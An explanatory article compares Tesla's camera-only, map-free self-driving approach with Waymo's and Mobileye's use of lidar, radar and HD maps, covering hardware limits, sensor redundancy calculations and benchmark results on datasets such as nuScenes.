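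Tesla says the new encoder brings a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, when a driver has to take over to prevent something dangerous. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gave no starting figure or driving conditions. Electrek, cited by Faisal, estimates about 50,000 miles between critical interventions for the new version, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous one. The claim concerns supervised driving and cannot be checked without Tesla's data.

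Version 15 also has a display called Reality View, which shows the car from a virtual camera above it. Musk said a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) generates the view as video (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*). The model builds the scene from the camera images and guesses what the cameras cannot see, so the picture can look realistic even where the car has measured nothing.

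### Learning from the fleet

Tesla's customers supply most of the training data. Their cars can record video together with what the human driver did, and Elluswamy said the fleet could provide 500 years of driving every day. Most of that driving is uneventful, so Tesla has to select what to train on. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy described 221 "triggers", conditions that made a car save a clip, such as a disagreement between radar and camera. The resulting training set for estimating distance and speed had a million ten-second clips picked for variety, only about 116 days of driving in total.

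To learn from the clips, the network also needs correct answers, and Tesla gets many of them by processing each whole clip after it is recorded. A stationary car's distance is uncertain at 100 metres, but a few seconds later the Tesla is 10 metres away, where the triangulation error in the earlier example is only 17 centimetres. The software can use the close frames to label the distant ones. In 2022 Tesla said its computers could label 10,000 trips in 12 hours, a job it estimated would take people five million hours.

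Later frames add little to the labels if an object stays far away or the cameras never get a clear view of it. Any consistent error in the cameras' calibration also ends up in the labels, which is one reason to check the labels against a different sensor.

End-to-end training relies less on such labels, because the network learns to match the driver's recorded actions. But competent drivers rarely drift half a metre towards a kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A network that makes a small steering error may end up in a position that is rare in its training data, make a larger error there, and drift further.

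Tesla can train the driving network on such situations in simulation. In 2021 it was using conventional computer graphics and had trained on 371 million simulated images. By 2025 it had a network that generates the video. Given the current scene and a steering command, this network predicts what all the cameras would record next, so a mistake by the driving network changes the video it receives. Engineers can also replay a real incident with newer software, or add a car that cuts in.

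Tesla also uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training rewards the good ones. In its notes for version 14.3.7, Tesla credits an upgrade to this stage with improvements in "a wide variety of driving scenarios". How well reinforcement learning works depends on how closely the simulator matches real roads. If simulated pedestrians always step back, for example, the network may learn to drive too close to them.

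### Glare, darkness and "photon counting"

Low sun is a problem for cameras. Most cameras convert the sensor's readings into a picture suited to the human eye, which typically reduces each colour value to 8 bits, or 256 levels. Tesla's engineers said in 2022 that their networks skipped this step and used the sensor's 12-bit readings, which have 4,096 levels. Musk calls this "direct photon counting" and told investors in April 2025 that it lets a Tesla drive almost straight at the sun.

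The name is misleading because an ordinary image sensor does not register photons one at a time. It collects electric charge for a fraction of a second and measures the total. Skipping the processing step can still preserve useful information.

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat produces a reading of 100 and the road behind produces 120. Sunlight scattered by the windscreen adds 2,000 to both. In the raw data the readings are 2,100 and 2,120, still 20 levels apart. If the camera scales them evenly to 256 levels, they become about 131 and 132, with almost no contrast between them.

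Photons also arrive at random. If each level stands for one photon, a reading of 2,100 varies by about 46 by chance, which is more than the difference the network has to detect. But an adult 100 metres away covers roughly 340 pixels at the focal length used earlier, and averaging over them reduces the variation to about 2.5, so a network can still find the pedestrian.

If the sun adds 4,000 instead, both readings reach the sensor's maximum of 4,095 and become identical, so no software can recover the difference from that frame. A shorter exposure would capture the bright areas better but the dark ones worse. Musk's claim is therefore plausible for moderate glare, but raw data cannot make a camera immune to the sun. Federal investigators are examining whether Teslas warn their drivers in time when the cameras fail.

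Dirt and water on the lens also remove information before it reaches the sensor. Version 14.2 added automatic front-camera washing on the 2026 Model Y, according to release notes reproduced by Tesla Oracle.

### What "map-free" means

Tesla says its cars need no pre-made maps and can drive on any road using only live video, according to Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025). Tesla's engineers have described the system in less absolute terms.

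Tesla's 2022 lane network used a coarse road map as well as video. Tesla said this was not an HD map, but it contained hints about the number of lanes on a road and how lanes connect at junctions. In 2025, Elluswamy listed navigation maps and the planned route for the next few miles among the system's inputs. Tesla has therefore confirmed that its cars use stored maps, though they do not use an HD map to find their exact position.

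Because Tesla's system doesn't rely on exact map positions, map errors are less dangerous for it than for a system that does. If the navigation map shows the wrong number of lanes, the cameras may correct it. But a map error may also cause the car to choose the wrong lane early, and the car lacks the advance notice of a hidden stop sign that an HD map would give.

Version 15 adds another kind of stored knowledge. Nedelea reports that its navigation learns from the routes other Teslas take, at first only at the start and end of a trip. If most cars bound for a shopping centre use the rear entrance, the next car can go there too. The system also uses a driver's parking history to help choose a space. Both give the car information about a place that its cameras have not yet seen, though neither is an HD map.

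Tesla's robotaxis also depend on local knowledge, because Tesla picks their streets in advance. Before the service opened in Austin in June 2025, Musk told CNBC that Tesla would keep the cars to the parts of the city it considered safest, and that they would avoid junctions unless Tesla was confident they could handle them. The limited service area does not prove that Tesla has mapped those streets in detail, since testing and regulation can also require a limited area, as they do for Waymo.

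The evidence about surveying is weaker. Luminar, a lidar maker, disclosed in 2024 that Tesla was its largest lidar customer in the first quarter, accounting for more than a tenth of its roughly $21 million in revenue. That is far too little to equip customers' cars but enough for a test fleet. Musk responded that Tesla no longer needed lidar even for validation (checking the cameras' distance estimates against a more exact sensor). But press reports in 2025 described Teslas with roof-mounted lidar, and repeated test drives, on Austin streets before the launch.

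Observers have read these reports as signs that Tesla was secretly making HD maps, but other explanations fit at least as well. A lidar car can measure errors in the cameras' estimates, supply labels for training, or test the software on the streets where it will work, without giving the robotaxi a stored map. Nobody can tell from a photograph of the car which purpose it serves, and Tesla has not confirmed loading an HD map into its robotaxis.

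The customers' cars provide better evidence that the software doesn't need an HD map, because they drive across North America, including on roads Tesla is unlikely to have surveyed. According to *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026), Musk says the robotaxis run the same version 15. If so, they can also drive without an HD map, although Tesla could still give them extra data about their service area.

### The limits of Hardware 3

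The network also has to be able to run on the computer in the car. Tesla introduced its third-generation computer, Hardware 3 (HW3), in 2019 and said it was sufficient for full self-driving. Some owners paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for the FSD software. In 2023 Tesla began installing a newer computer, Hardware 4, which it now calls AI4.

Musk admitted in April 2026 that HW3 could not support unsupervised driving. He explained why in more detail at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 3 December, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said HW3's effective memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from memory, is about an eighth of AI4's, not the third that Tesla had designed for. He blamed a component that another company had designed for the chip's network controller and said it looked like a hardware defect, but he did not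 name the supplier or say when Tesla had discovered the problem. About four million cars have HW3.

The published memory bandwidth is 68 gigabytes a second for HW3 and 224 for AI4. If Musk is right that HW3 has an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, HW3 achieves 28 gigabytes a second, or about 40 per cent of its published speed.

The missing bandwidth matters because a chip has to read a large network's parameters from memory every time it runs the network. A network with one billion one-byte parameters, run 36 times a second, would need 36 gigabytes a second for the parameters alone. HW3 could have managed that at its published speed, but not at 28 gigabytes a second. AI4 could run the same network using less than half of its bandwidth.

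Tesla can work around the bandwidth limit by using a smaller network, running it less often or storing each parameter less precisely. HW3 owners therefore have a cut-down, supervised edition of version 14. Musk called the bandwidth gap a fundamental limitation (Schock, 2026, *Tesla HW3*), so version 15's larger model is unlikely to fit. Tesla had previously said HW3 fell short because self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected.

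Older cars have weaker cameras as well. Their sensors have about 1.2 million pixels, compared with about 5 million on AI4 cars. For the same field of view, the newer cameras have about twice as many pixels along each side, and so about twice the focal length in pixels. By the triangulation formula, the older cameras' distance error is about twice as large. Upgrading only the computer would not remove that difference.

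In April Musk proposed small factories where Tesla would replace both computers and cameras. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that investors asked about upgrades again before the October call, but Tesla skipped the question while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars the following year. In December Musk instead agreed to let HW3 owners transfer their FSD purchase to a new car and to give them a discount. He announced no amount, date or conditions, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Schock considers the retrofit plan practically dead, but 快科技 reports only that Musk gave no update on it.

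An owner who accepts the offer will still have to watch the road, because version 15 requires supervision on AI4 cars too. Tesla's AI chief has said the target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027.

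## The arguments for and against cameras alone and driving without HD maps

Tesla's plan to let customers' cars drive unsupervised assumes that cameras and a large enough neural network can handle all of the driving, which Waymo's managers dispute. The two companies also disagree about HD maps and end-to-end networks, but those are separate questions.

### Humans drive with their eyes

Musk made the case for cameras to investors at Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019. He and Andrej Karpathy repeatedly argued that humans drive using only their eyes (Niedermeyer, 2019, *Tesla's Autonomy Day Presentation Leaves Biggest Questions Unanswered*). Musk also called lidar "a fool's errand" and compared a car's set of lidars to "a whole bunch of expensive appendixes", New Atlas reported.

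The argument for cameras alone has merit. People drive competently by sight, which shows that light carries enough information to drive at a human standard. A computer can also watch every direction at once and does not get drunk, tired or distracted, so a car whose cameras were no better than human eyes might still crash less often than a human driver.

Waymo accepts part of this argument. In a 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, Dolgov called human drivers a "proof of existence". He said cameras alone were a reasonable choice for roughly matching human performance or for building a driver-assistance product, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*. Mobileye goes further, saying camera-only cars can be safer than human drivers, but not by enough, according to SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other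 autonomous car*.

But the fact that people can drive by sight does not show how good a car's cameras and computer must be to do the same. In 2019 Tesla said Hardware 3 was the only upgrade its cars needed to reach Level 5, and in 2026 Musk admitted that Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving.

The fact that humans drive by sight also does not show that cameras are enough to drive much more safely than humans, as Tesla now promises. On the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, quoted in *Tesla Q1 Earnings*, Musk said the newer AI4 computer should allow unsupervised driving "far greater than human safety levels". Constant attention would prevent many crashes, but it does not help when a driver is looking straight at a hazard and cannot see it. In his talk, Dolgov showed examples, including children chasing dogs across an unlit street, where the camera image was nearly useless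 and the lidar image was clear.

### Where safety levels off

Engineers count reliability in "nines", so a system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Dolgov's rule of thumb is that each extra nine takes about ten times as much work as the last. He argues that with "weak sensing" the safety curve "flattens out way too early", so a developer who picks the technology that improves fastest at first may get stuck before reaching the standard a driverless car needs.

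A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a car's total failure rate is the sum of its software failures and its sensing failures, in which the sensors do not register a hazard in time. The rate of software failures falls tenfold each time the developer does ten times as much work, while the rate of sensing failures stays constant. Suppose also that a camera-only car starts with one software failure every 1,000 miles and has one sensing failure every million miles. A car with lidar and radar starts with one software failure every 100 miles, because its software is harder to build, but has only one sensing failure every 100 million miles.

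| Work done | Miles between failures, cameras alone | Miles between failures, cameras, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 91,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 910,000 | 990,000 |
| 100,000 | 990,000 | 9,100,000 |

The camera-only car is ahead for a long time and then stops improving. Nothing in its early progress shows that it will stall, because the first two steps look like steady tenfold gains.

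These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones. If Tesla's cameras failed to show a hazard only once in a billion miles, the levelling-off would not matter. Dolgov's examples show that such failures occur but not how often. However, Waymo also told Axios that its models' perception was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed.

A car can also reduce sensing failures by slowing down. Suppose its cameras can pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes only 50 metres ahead. With a half-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres to stop from 45 mph and 57 metres from 56 mph, so it could stop in time only at the lower speed. However, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a Mobileye paper, notes that a car which assumed the worst about every spot hidden behind a building or parked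 vehicle would drive far too defensively. Slowing down also requires the car to detect that its view is poor, which is easier in fog than when the network has mistaken a pedestrian for empty road.

On an earnings call in mid-2026, Ashok Elluswamy said Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", which in his view validated the camera-only approach. DSHR's Blog (2026) objects that Tesla decides which incidents are notable.

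The number of miles is also too small. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the standard formula, under which a car has to drive about 3 × *M* miles without an event to show with 95 per cent confidence that the event happens less than once every *M* miles. So 380,000 miles without a notable incident rule out a rate of one every 100,000 miles but not one every 150,000. The same paper gives a rate for German roads of at most one death per 250 million kilometres, so a developer would need at least 750 million kilometres without a death to show that its cars do as well. Waymo's 220 million driverless miles, about 350 million kilometres, fall short of that too.

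### When the sensors disagree

Musk's other main argument is that extra sensors make a car less safe. He has not always thought so. In September 2016, Tesla planned to make radar Autopilot's primary sensor, according to Fortune (2016). On 10 April 2021, shortly before Tesla dropped radar, Musk asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision is much more precise, so Tesla should improve vision instead of combining the two, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021).

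In August 2025 Musk extended the claim to lidar. Teslarati reported that Uber's chief executive had argued for adding it because a solid-state lidar now cost about $500. Musk replied in a post that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention".

Disagreement between sensors is a real problem for a car that uses each sensor separately to decide whether there is an obstacle. Suppose each of two sensors falsely reports an obstacle once every 10,000 miles. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it brakes needlessly every 5,000 miles, and the car behind may hit it. If it brakes only when both report one, it rarely brakes needlessly, but it will hit anything that either sensor misses.

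However, a car can combine the sensors' measurements instead of choosing between them, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose a camera's estimate of a distance is typically off by 10 metres and a lidar's by 10 centimetres, and the errors are unrelated. The best combination gives the lidar 10,000 times the camera's weight, and its error is slightly below 10 centimetres. With the right weights, adding a worse sensor never increases the error. With equal weights, the error would be 5 metres, 50 times that of the lidar alone.

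Musk's argument therefore holds against badly combined sensors. Fred Lambert, whose Electrek article *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) is hostile to Musk, agrees that poorly fused data adds noise. It is also hard to decide how much weight to give each sensor, because the right weights change with conditions. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that low sun degrades a camera but not lidar, while fog can degrade lidar more or less than a camera, depending on the size of the droplets. A network has to learn the right weights from examples, including examples of rare weather.

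In May 2021 Musk told Lambert in a direct message that pure vision was safer than vision combined with the radar Tesla had. But he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", and said no such radar existed. That was a reasonable position about one coarse sensor, but it does not support his 2025 claim about lidar and radar in general, now that Waymo's cars carry high-resolution radars. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defended even the old radar, saying it gave Tesla a way to check error-prone computer vision, according to Carscoops.

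Musk also said that Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways" because of sensor contention. By then Waymo had been testing driverless cars on freeways for years, with employees as passengers.

A commenter under *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* (2019), on the Brad Ideas blog, takes Musk's description of lidar as a "crutch" to mean that it helps early in development but distracts engineers from solving computer vision, which they will have to do anyway. Mobileye avoided this problem by building one test car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on lidar and radar alone.

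### What a second sensor is worth

Mobileye built two systems mainly for safety. In its driverless car, the camera system and the lidar-radar system each have to detect everything around the car, and each builds its own picture of the road. Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment (Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*, 2020).

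Suppose the first system misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and the second misses 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 10 million times (10,000 × 1,000). But some hazards may defeat both systems for the same reason, such as heavy spray or an object half hidden behind a van. If *s* is the share of the first system's misses that the second is bound to share, then:

chance that both miss = 1/10,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 1/1,000)

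If *s* is 1 per cent, the result is about 1.1 in a million, which is 11 times the independent figure. Improving the second system tenfold would barely help, because the shared misses alone account for 1 in a million. Still, the pair does about 90 times better than the first system alone.

The real value of *s* is hard to know. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition networks with different data, designs and starting points, and even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.6. Sharing 1 per cent of misses, as in the example above, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.003. Their networks classified small pictures of letters, digits and objects, and all saw the same pictures. When the researchers gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, the correlation fell, but not enough to give the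 full benefit of independent errors. A lidar and a camera differ far more than two views of a digit, so their misses probably overlap less.

Mobileye also claims that two separate systems are much easier to test. The company argues that if each fails less than once in 30,000 hours, the pair fails about once in a billion hours, and this can be proved without driving a billion hours. An article carried by MacSurfer points out that this assumes the systems fail independently. If 1 per cent of each system's failures were shared, the two would fail together about once in 3 million hours.

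Testing each system separately cannot show how often both fail together. Developers would have to collect the camera system's failures and check whether the lidar-radar system failed at the same moments. By the formula used for Tesla's miles, they would need about 300 camera failures, none of them shared, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are shared. At one camera failure per 30,000 hours, that would take 9 million hours, or about ten years of non-stop driving by 100 cars.

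This calculation doesn't apply to Waymo's car. Its camera, lidar and radar data feed a single model that estimates the scene, so there are no separate answers whose chances of error could be multiplied. Dolgov said the sensors are "not backups to each other", and Mobileye's *True Redundancy* calls sensors used in this way complementary rather than redundant.

By keeping its systems separate, Mobileye loses some of the benefit of sensor fusion, which can detect a pedestrian by combining two signals that are each too faint alone.

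But a mistake in the shared model can make the car miss a hazard that every sensor registered. Suppose Waymo's sensors together fail to register 1 hazard in 10 million, and the model misinterprets 1 in a million of those they do register. The car then misses about 1.1 in a million, and better sensors would hardly reduce that rate. Waymo's path checker and backup braking system are therefore important to the extent that they do not rely on the same model.

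Tesla's cameras also feed a single network, so its cars can make the same kind of mistake. Their sensors also share more weaknesses. Where two cameras' views overlap, one can make up for a dirty lens on the other, but fog affects them all.

### The case for and against HD maps

At Autonomy Day, Musk called high-precision maps a "really bad idea" and said they make a system "extremely brittle". He said Tesla had briefly tried using precise lane lines and decided it was a "huge mistake", according to 9to5Google. He later called Waymo's system "fragile" because it needed constant map updates and worked only in an area of about 50 square miles, according to InsideEVs. His two objections were that out-of-date maps mislead the car and that maps confine it to surveyed streets.

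An out-of-date map is dangerous if the car follows it without checking it against its sensors. Waymo says its cars treat the map as one more input, a kind of memory, so the redundancy calculation applies here too. Suppose the cameras miss 1 stop sign in 1,000, and 1 sign in 10,000 is missing from the map because it is new. If the car stops whenever either source shows a sign, it drives through about 1 in 10 million, provided that the errors are independent. Independence is more plausible here than for two sensors, because low sun can impair both sensors but does not make a sign more likely to be new. Roadworks are an exception, because a temporary sign is probably missing from the map and may also be badly placed or partly hidden. The car will also stop unnecessarily where workers have removed a sign that is still on the map. The calculation also assumes that the network has not learned to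 ignore the cameras when the map disagrees.

Musk's other objection has weakened as Waymo has grown. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint in 2026 that Waymo had opened to riders in four cities in one day. When asked what carries over least well to new places, he did not mention mapping but named winter weather, which needs heated sensors and practice on slippery roads.

The objection to HD maps is stronger for cars that people own. A robotaxi company chooses its streets and spreads the cost of mapping them over many trips. An owner may drive anywhere, including on rural roads that few other cars use, where no fleet would quickly detect a change. Tesla sells to such owners, so avoiding HD maps makes sense for it even if the maps would make each trip somewhat safer.

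Waymo defends maps less firmly than lidar. In an August 2026 company post, Srikanth Thirumalai calls multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable" but HD maps only "a powerful 'prior'", meaning information the car has before it senses its surroundings. He gives good reasons for having a map, including help in poor visibility and on complicated roads, but none of them shows that a car cannot drive safely without one. He went further with Axios, saying that better AI cannot fully make up for a missing map.

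### More data or more structure

Finally, Tesla argues that a large network trained on enough driving will drive better than software divided into parts, because each division discards information. On an April 2025 earnings call, quoted by Automotive World (2025), Musk described the company's bet as "a pure AI solution with cameras".

Waymo agrees with much of this. In his post, Thirumalai dismisses the industry's old collections of small models as "modular spaghetti" and says data, not "brittle human priors", should determine what matters. But he rejects a network that turns pixels into steering commands with nothing in between for engineers or other software to check. He calls a separate layer that checks each path "non-negotiable" for driverless cars at scale.

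Dolgov gave Cheeky Pint a further reason related to training. The simulator has to generate complete images for every simulated moment if the driving system accepts only camera images, but it can skip them for much of the training if the system also represents objects, roads and signs explicitly. Seven 5-megapixel cameras at 36 frames a second produce 1.26 billion pixels a second, while describing 200 road users with ten numbers each, ten times a second, takes 20,000 numbers a second. Dolgov said Waymo needs both kinds of simulation. Representing objects explicitly also makes it easier to write rules for scoring the driving, such as a penalty for passing too close to a cyclist.

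The readable outputs of Tesla's network are only a partial answer, because they could correctly show a pedestrian while the network steered towards them. Only a separate check could then stop the car.

Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo has described one such system, EMMA, in detail. According to *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025), EMMA can process only a few image frames and uses no lidar or radar. Its shortcomings therefore do not show whether an end-to-end network would fail if it had lidar or as much video as Tesla's network receives.

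More data cannot solve every problem either. Niedermeyer argued in 2019 that recordings from a few sensors might lack the information needed to identify a difficult situation or teach the network to handle it. In the levelling-off model, more data reduces software failures but leaves most sensing failures. It would still prevent some sensing failures, because a network can learn to expect what it cannot see, such as a child running after a ball.

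Axios noted that the standards Waymo is asking the industry to adopt favour the company that has done the most testing, and that rapid advances in AI could still provide a faster route. Asked about camera-only cars at a conference in August 2025, Thirumalai would not say whether they were safe for public roads, but he said that if someone matched Waymo's safety at its scale with a different system, "that's great. We'll take that."

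## Laboratory comparisons of sensors and maps

Researchers can use recorded drives to test how much cameras miss and whether extra sensors help. Many use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 20-second driving scenes recorded by cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. People labelled the objects and lanes afterwards. Researchers can give a network data from different sensors, or different maps, for the same streets and compare its output with the labels.

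### How detection scores work

The usual score for detecting objects is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. Suppose a scene contains three pedestrians and a detector makes four reports, ranked from most to least confident.

| Report | What is really there | Correct within 1 metre? | Correct within 2 metres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pedestrian 0.3 m from the reported spot | Yes | Yes |
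| 2 | Nothing | No | No |
| 3 | A pedestrian 1.2 m from the reported spot | No | Yes |
| 4 | Nothing | No | No |

With a tolerance of 2 metres, the detector's first report correctly locates a pedestrian, for a precision of 1.00. It finds a second pedestrian on its third report, when two of the three reports are correct, for a precision of 0.67. It never finds the third pedestrian, so the third value is 0. The average precision is the mean of these three values, 0.56. With a tolerance of 1 metre, only the first report is correct, and the average precision is 0.33.

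The nuScenes benchmark averages the results for tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, according to *RLG-TPV* (2026). That gives 0.44 here, or 44 on the 100-point scale. The benchmark then averages the scores for ten types of object. Its exact formula also smooths the values slightly. A detector loses points if it detects a pedestrian but places them a metre out, so the score penalises cameras for errors in estimating distance.

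### Cameras, lidar and both together

Networks that combine cameras and lidar score highest. *SARFusion* (2026) reports 72.5 on the nuScenes test set for such a network. The best camera-only score in *PQR3D* (2026) is 64.9, but that network uses video from after the moment it is analysing, which a moving car cannot have. Among the camera-only networks listed there that use no later video and process the images only once, the best score is 63.1.

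Recent camera-only networks score about as well as lidar-only detectors from 2021 and 2022, which scored 58.0 and 65.5. Much of the cameras' progress comes from software. StreamPETR, a camera-only network from 2023, scores 55.0 with a smaller image-processing network and 62.0 with a larger one and slightly taller images. This supports Tesla's argument for larger networks, at least for detecting objects.

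Adding cameras to a fixed lidar detector shows how much the cameras contribute. In one case cited by *CLOCs-R* (2026), this raised a 2021 detector's score from 58.0 to 63.1. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) used camera images solely to check the same detector's output, without retraining it, and raised its score from 59.6 to 63.0 on a different part of the data.

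Radar seems to add less. With small images, a network called CRN scored 49.0 using cameras and radar, and *PQR3D* scored 48.6 using cameras alone. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in other ways.

### Which objects each sensor misses

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes. They recorded which detector found each object, because a single score does not show where the sensors differ.

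| Distance from the car | Found by cameras | Found by lidar | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 81% | 84% | 95% |
| 10–30 m | 58% | 69% | 80% |
| 30–50 m | 38% | 57% | 65% |
| Over 50 m | 23% | 38% | 42% |

Lidar and cameras are nearly equal at close range, and lidar's lead is largest between 30 and 50 metres. Lidar detected 71 per cent of trucks, compared with 49 per cent for cameras. But cameras detected slightly more traffic cones, 47 per cent against 45, because a small object returns few laser points. Cones matter because they mark roadworks, where a stored map is most likely to be wrong.

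Some of these misses are errors of position. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the detector's outline, seen from above, overlapped the true one by at least 30 per cent of their combined area. A pedestrian's outline might be 0.7 metres square, so an error of 0.4 metres would count as a miss. The outline of a car 4.5 metres long could be misplaced by 2.4 metres along its length and the car would still count as found. The cameras therefore probably detected more pedestrians than the 42 per cent reported in the study.

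The results also give an estimate of *s*, the share of one system's misses that a second system is bound to miss too. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects, the lidar detector missed 15.6 per cent and both missed 5.2 per cent. If the misses were independent, both would have missed only 2.9 per cent. By the formula used earlier for Mobileye's two systems, *s* is about 14 per cent. Even if lidar detected every other object the cameras missed, it would then cut the cameras' misses only to about a seventh.

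Deployed cars follow objects over time and use better detectors, so their *s* may be much lower. But the estimate shows that using different kinds of sensor does not by itself make errors independent.

### Whether an extra sensor can do harm

Musk's "sensor contention" argument depends on whether a network can learn how far to trust each sensor. Cao and colleagues tested this by giving four existing fusion networks a map of where each sensor tends to be reliable. The map raised one network's score by 1.3 points but the most adaptive network's by only 0.1, probably because that network had already learned most of what the map contained. When the researchers gave one network random reliability values instead, its score fell by 0.2 points. Poor weighting of the sensors therefore does some harm, but networks can learn to avoid it.

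A planning experiment gives Musk's argument more support. *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) describes a planner that uses lidar to choose which parts of the camera images to process. Its planned paths had an average error of 0.520 metres. When the researchers also fed lidar features into the planner, the error rose to 0.569 metres, even though the network was 24 per cent larger. More sensor data can therefore make a particular network worse, but the difference here is only 5 centimetres, and both versions needed lidar.

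### Rain and darkness

There is less evidence on bad weather and night, where the case for lidar and radar should be strongest. Cao and colleagues left out weather and lighting because datasets label them for a whole scene, not for each object, so a "rain" label cannot explain why a camera detected one pedestrian and missed the next. *SARFusion* reports that its advantage over other networks that combine sensor data grows in degraded conditions, but this result does not compare the sensors with one another.

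*ObsDriveBench* (2026) tests how extra sensors affect language models that answer questions about driving scenes in bad weather. Adding lidar and radar to the cameras raised the average score for spatial reasoning by 4.5 points for a general-purpose model, but by only 1.8 and 0.7 points for two models specialised for driving. For the model that gained 0.7 points, adding lidar alone changed the scores at night and in rain by less than 0.3 points. But these models answer in words and started out as vision models, so they may make poor use of lidar data, and the results do not show how much lidar would help a detector find a pedestrian on a dark road.

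### Waymo's removal of sensors

Waymo could compare sensors better than a university could because it has the cars, the recordings and a system that uses cameras, lidar and radar. According to Axios, Waymo found in comparisons during training that its models perceive far better with all three. Neither the article nor Waymo's post from the same day gives a score, a test set or a separate result for each sensor.

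How Waymo removed the sensors also matters. If engineers switch off the lidar in a network that has always had it, the network may do badly because it never learned to manage without it. *SafeMap* (Hao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a network that infers lanes from six cameras. Removing the front camera cut its mapping score from 50.3 to 31.3. A version trained to cope with missing cameras scored 52.5 with all six and 42.4 without the front one, nearly halving the drop.

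The positions of the remaining sensors also matter. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a computer model of a Level 4 car's sensor layout, from which researchers removed parts one at a time. Only the rear camera could be removed without breaking the safety requirements, and none of the 612 cases with two parts removed was acceptable. But when the researchers gave the missing sensor's job to another of the same type, 112 of 192 cases allowed a removal that had failed before. So a sensor that one car needs may be unnecessary in a car designed without it. Tesla designed its cars' software around cameras, and Waymo's reported result does not show how well a comparable camera-only design would perform.

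### How a network draws a map

Researchers test HD maps differently, by measuring how much of one a network can infer as the car drives, a task called online mapping. The network first extracts visual features from each camera image and places them on a grid of the road seen from above. *SatMap* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) uses a grid 60 metres long and 30 metres wide, with cells 0.75 metres across.

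A decoder then fills a fixed number of slots, each with an object type, such as lane divider, road edge or pedestrian crossing, and a series of points that trace the object's shape. The system in *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, which ran on a campus golf cart, uses 20 points per object. During training, the software pairs each true line with the closest prediction and adjusts the network to reduce the differences between them.

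Online mapping uses mAP too, but it has to compare shapes instead of single positions. For the predicted points *A* and the true points *B*, the golf-cart paper defines the distance between the two shapes as:

average over *A* of (distance to nearest point in *B*)² + average over *B* of (distance to nearest point in *A*)²

A prediction counts as correct if the result is below a set limit, and the score is the average over limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A map can score points under this formula and still be too inaccurate to drive by. A long lane line drawn 0.87 metres to one side of the real one just meets the loosest limit (0.75 + 0.75). If both lines of a 3.5-metre lane were off by that much in the same direction, a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of the inferred lane would cross the real line by about 7 centimetres.

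### Adding satellite images and navigation maps

Mazumder and Flohr's SatMap adds satellite images to the camera input, which helps where a parked lorry hides the lane lines. It scored 67.8, while an older network called MapTR scored 50.3 with cameras alone and 62.5 with cameras and lidar. Mazumder and Flohr report these differences as relative gains of 34.8 and 8.5 per cent. The best camera-only network in the same comparison scored 66.7, only 1.1 points behind SatMap.

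Longer training raised MapTR to 58.7 and SatMap to 72.7, so the satellite images do seem to help. But they are also a kind of stored map. The car has to know where it is to load the right image, and the image may be out of date.

A navigation map helps less near the car. Adding one to MapTR lowered its score from 50.3 to 49.4. In August 2026, *Driver2Map* (Yin, Xia and colleagues) tested a navigation map and satellite images together. The best camera-only network in its comparison scored 59.1. Its own network scored 59.7 with cameras and a navigation map, 60.2 with cameras and satellite images, and 62.9 with all three.

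### Distance, rain and missing views

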